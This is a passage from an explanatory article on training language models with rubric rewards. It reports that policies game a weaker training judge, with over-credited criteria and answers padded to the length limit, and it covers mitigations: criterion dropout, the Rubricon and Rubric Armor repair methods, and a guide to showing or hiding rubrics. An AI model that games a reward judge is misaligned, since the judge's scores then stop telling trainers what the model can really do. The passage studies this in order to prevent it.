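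Every 20 steps, the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to prompts from outside the training data. Yang and colleagues tracked the gap between the two judges' scores and the share of criteria that were over-credited, meaning that only the training judge accepted them.

Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical policy peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 percent. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak, and late in training every answer ran to the length limit.

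The table compares training without dropout to training that drops about half the criteria. Each figure is an average over steps 400 to 600, in percent or percentage points.

| Policy | Stronger judge's score | Gap between judges | Over-credited share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 → 30.1 | 40.3 → 38.4 | 40.4 → 37.2 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 → 57.4 | 37.2 → 29.5 | 37.3 → 29.5 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 → 26.2 | 46.9 → 44.4 | 47.1 → 41.2 |
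| 4B, science | 41.6 → 43.7 | 46.6 → 43.2 | 46.7 → 43.4 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 → 16.3 | 50.0 → 52.5 | 57.6 → 55.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 → 37.8 | 48.1 → 43.9 | 48.3 → 44.1 |

Dropout reduced over-crediting in every case and raised the stronger judge's score in five of six. For the largest policy, the gains were greatest on demanding criteria. In science, the stronger judge accepted 55.9 percent of comparison criteria, up from 41.9 percent. The advantage lasted when the 8-billion-parameter runs continued for two passes through the data.

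The medical gains are less certain than the table suggests. Every figure comes from a single training run, except the one for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, which Yang and colleagues trained twice with half the criteria dropped. One run scored 26.2 and the other 23.1, no better than the 23.2 without dropout. The largest policy's gain of 7.0 points in science is much harder to explain by chance.

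Dropout also slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. The largest policy's best science score without dropout was 67.5, ten points above its late average with dropout. Stopping training at that peak would have helped more than dropout, but a trainer needs a stronger judge, or a measure like Mahmoud and colleagues' self-internalization gap, to identify the peak.

#### Why it might work

Dropping criteria doesn't change what the policy gains on average. Let $\delta_k$ be how far an answer stands above its group on criterion $k$, and $w_k$ that criterion's weight. Before GRPO's scaling, the answer's advantage with the full rubric is $u = \sum_k w_k \delta_k$. If the algorithm drops each criterion with probability $f$, the advantage has

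$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\,u, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Two answers can both be 4 points ahead of their group, one because of a single 4-point criterion and the other because of four 1-point criteria. With half the criteria dropped, both are 2 points ahead on average. But the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, so its standard deviation is 2, compared with 1 for the second. The training signal is therefore noisier for tricks that exploit one criterion than for answers that are better in many ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not an established mechanism.

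Rubrics often contain redundant criteria, which weakens the effect of dropout. If two criteria both reward stating that nursemaid's elbow peaks between ages 2 and 3, dropping each independently with a probability of one half removes that reward only a quarter of the time. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so the reward disappears half the time. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points across the six combinations of domain and model size. The largest gain comes from the policy with repeated runs, and in that policy's earlier pair of runs, block dropout was 1.1 points worse.

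Dropping anywhere from 20 to 50 percent of the rubric seems to make little difference to the results. Dropping 60 percent did slightly worse than dropping nothing, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most, scored 1.2 points lower than ordinary training, but that is well within the variation between repeated runs.

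Dropout probably wouldn't make a visible rubric safe. The policy would still earn reward on average for every listed criterion and none for anything else, so it would still have a reason to cover the list and stop there. Dropout might do more against tricks that fool the judge, which is what the evidence for it is about.

### Repairing the rubric first

Showing a rubric is most dangerous when it leaves out things that matter, and two recent methods search for such omissions before training starts.

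In *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), one model writes an answer that satisfies every criterion in a rubric. A second model, which sees only the task and the answer, lists what is missing, and a third step turns the omissions into new criteria. The first model, like a policy shown its rubric, can read the criteria, so a trainer could use this procedure to preview what a visible rubric would produce. If the second model finds few omissions, showing the rubric is less risky. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting rubrics scored 4.5 percent higher on HealthBench than one trained on rubrics from the best competing automatic method.

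Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take a more adversarial approach in *Rubric Armor*. An attacker writes a bad answer that still earns the full reward. In their simplest example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the rubric checks only the name. Once a separate judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric until the bad answer loses points, and the cycle repeats up to seven times. On average over nine test sets, the repaired rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt.

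In both methods, language models do the writing and the reviewing, so an omission that both models miss will remain. Reading the rubric for faults isn't a reliable substitute. Aich and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 both undamaged rubrics and ones they had deliberately damaged, and asked it to name the fault or say that there was none. It recognized only 18 percent of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

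### Matching the arrangement to the conditions

In the table, "tested" means a training experiment supports the entry, usually with rubric scores rather than a direct measure of gaming. "Inferred" means the entry is based on coding benchmarks, theory or the mechanics of training.

| Condition | Arrangement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The rubric demands something nobody could infer | State it in the request, or delete it | Inferred |
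| The rubric omits much that matters | Repair it before training | Tested |
| The rubric still has gaps after repair | Hide the criteria, or state only the aims | Inferred |
| The rubric covers nearly everything that matters | Show it if that speeds up learning | Inferred |
| The policy rarely meets important criteria unprompted | Show a few early, then withdraw them | Tested, with conflicting results |
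| The policy already meets most criteria | Hide the rubric | Inferred |
| The trainer can afford only a weak judge | Let a teacher model read the rubric, or hide it and drop up to half the criteria from the reward at random | Tested |
| The trainer can afford a strong judge | Reward with the strong judge, and compare answers without the rubric to catch omissions | Tested |
| Users won't supply criteria | Remove the criteria from the prompt before training ends | Tested |
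| Users will supply criteria | Mix prompts with and without criteria throughout training | Inferred |

Some of these conditions can conflict when they hold at once. The hardest case is probably an incomplete rubric for a task that the policy can barely do, because the policy needs the rubric's help but could be misled by it. A reasonable compromise would be to show only criteria that an expert has confirmed are worth meeting, and to withdraw them once the policy regularly meets them without help. For a user with a sore ear, that might mean briefly showing the criterion about asking what the drops are, and never showing the one that rewards a list of causes.
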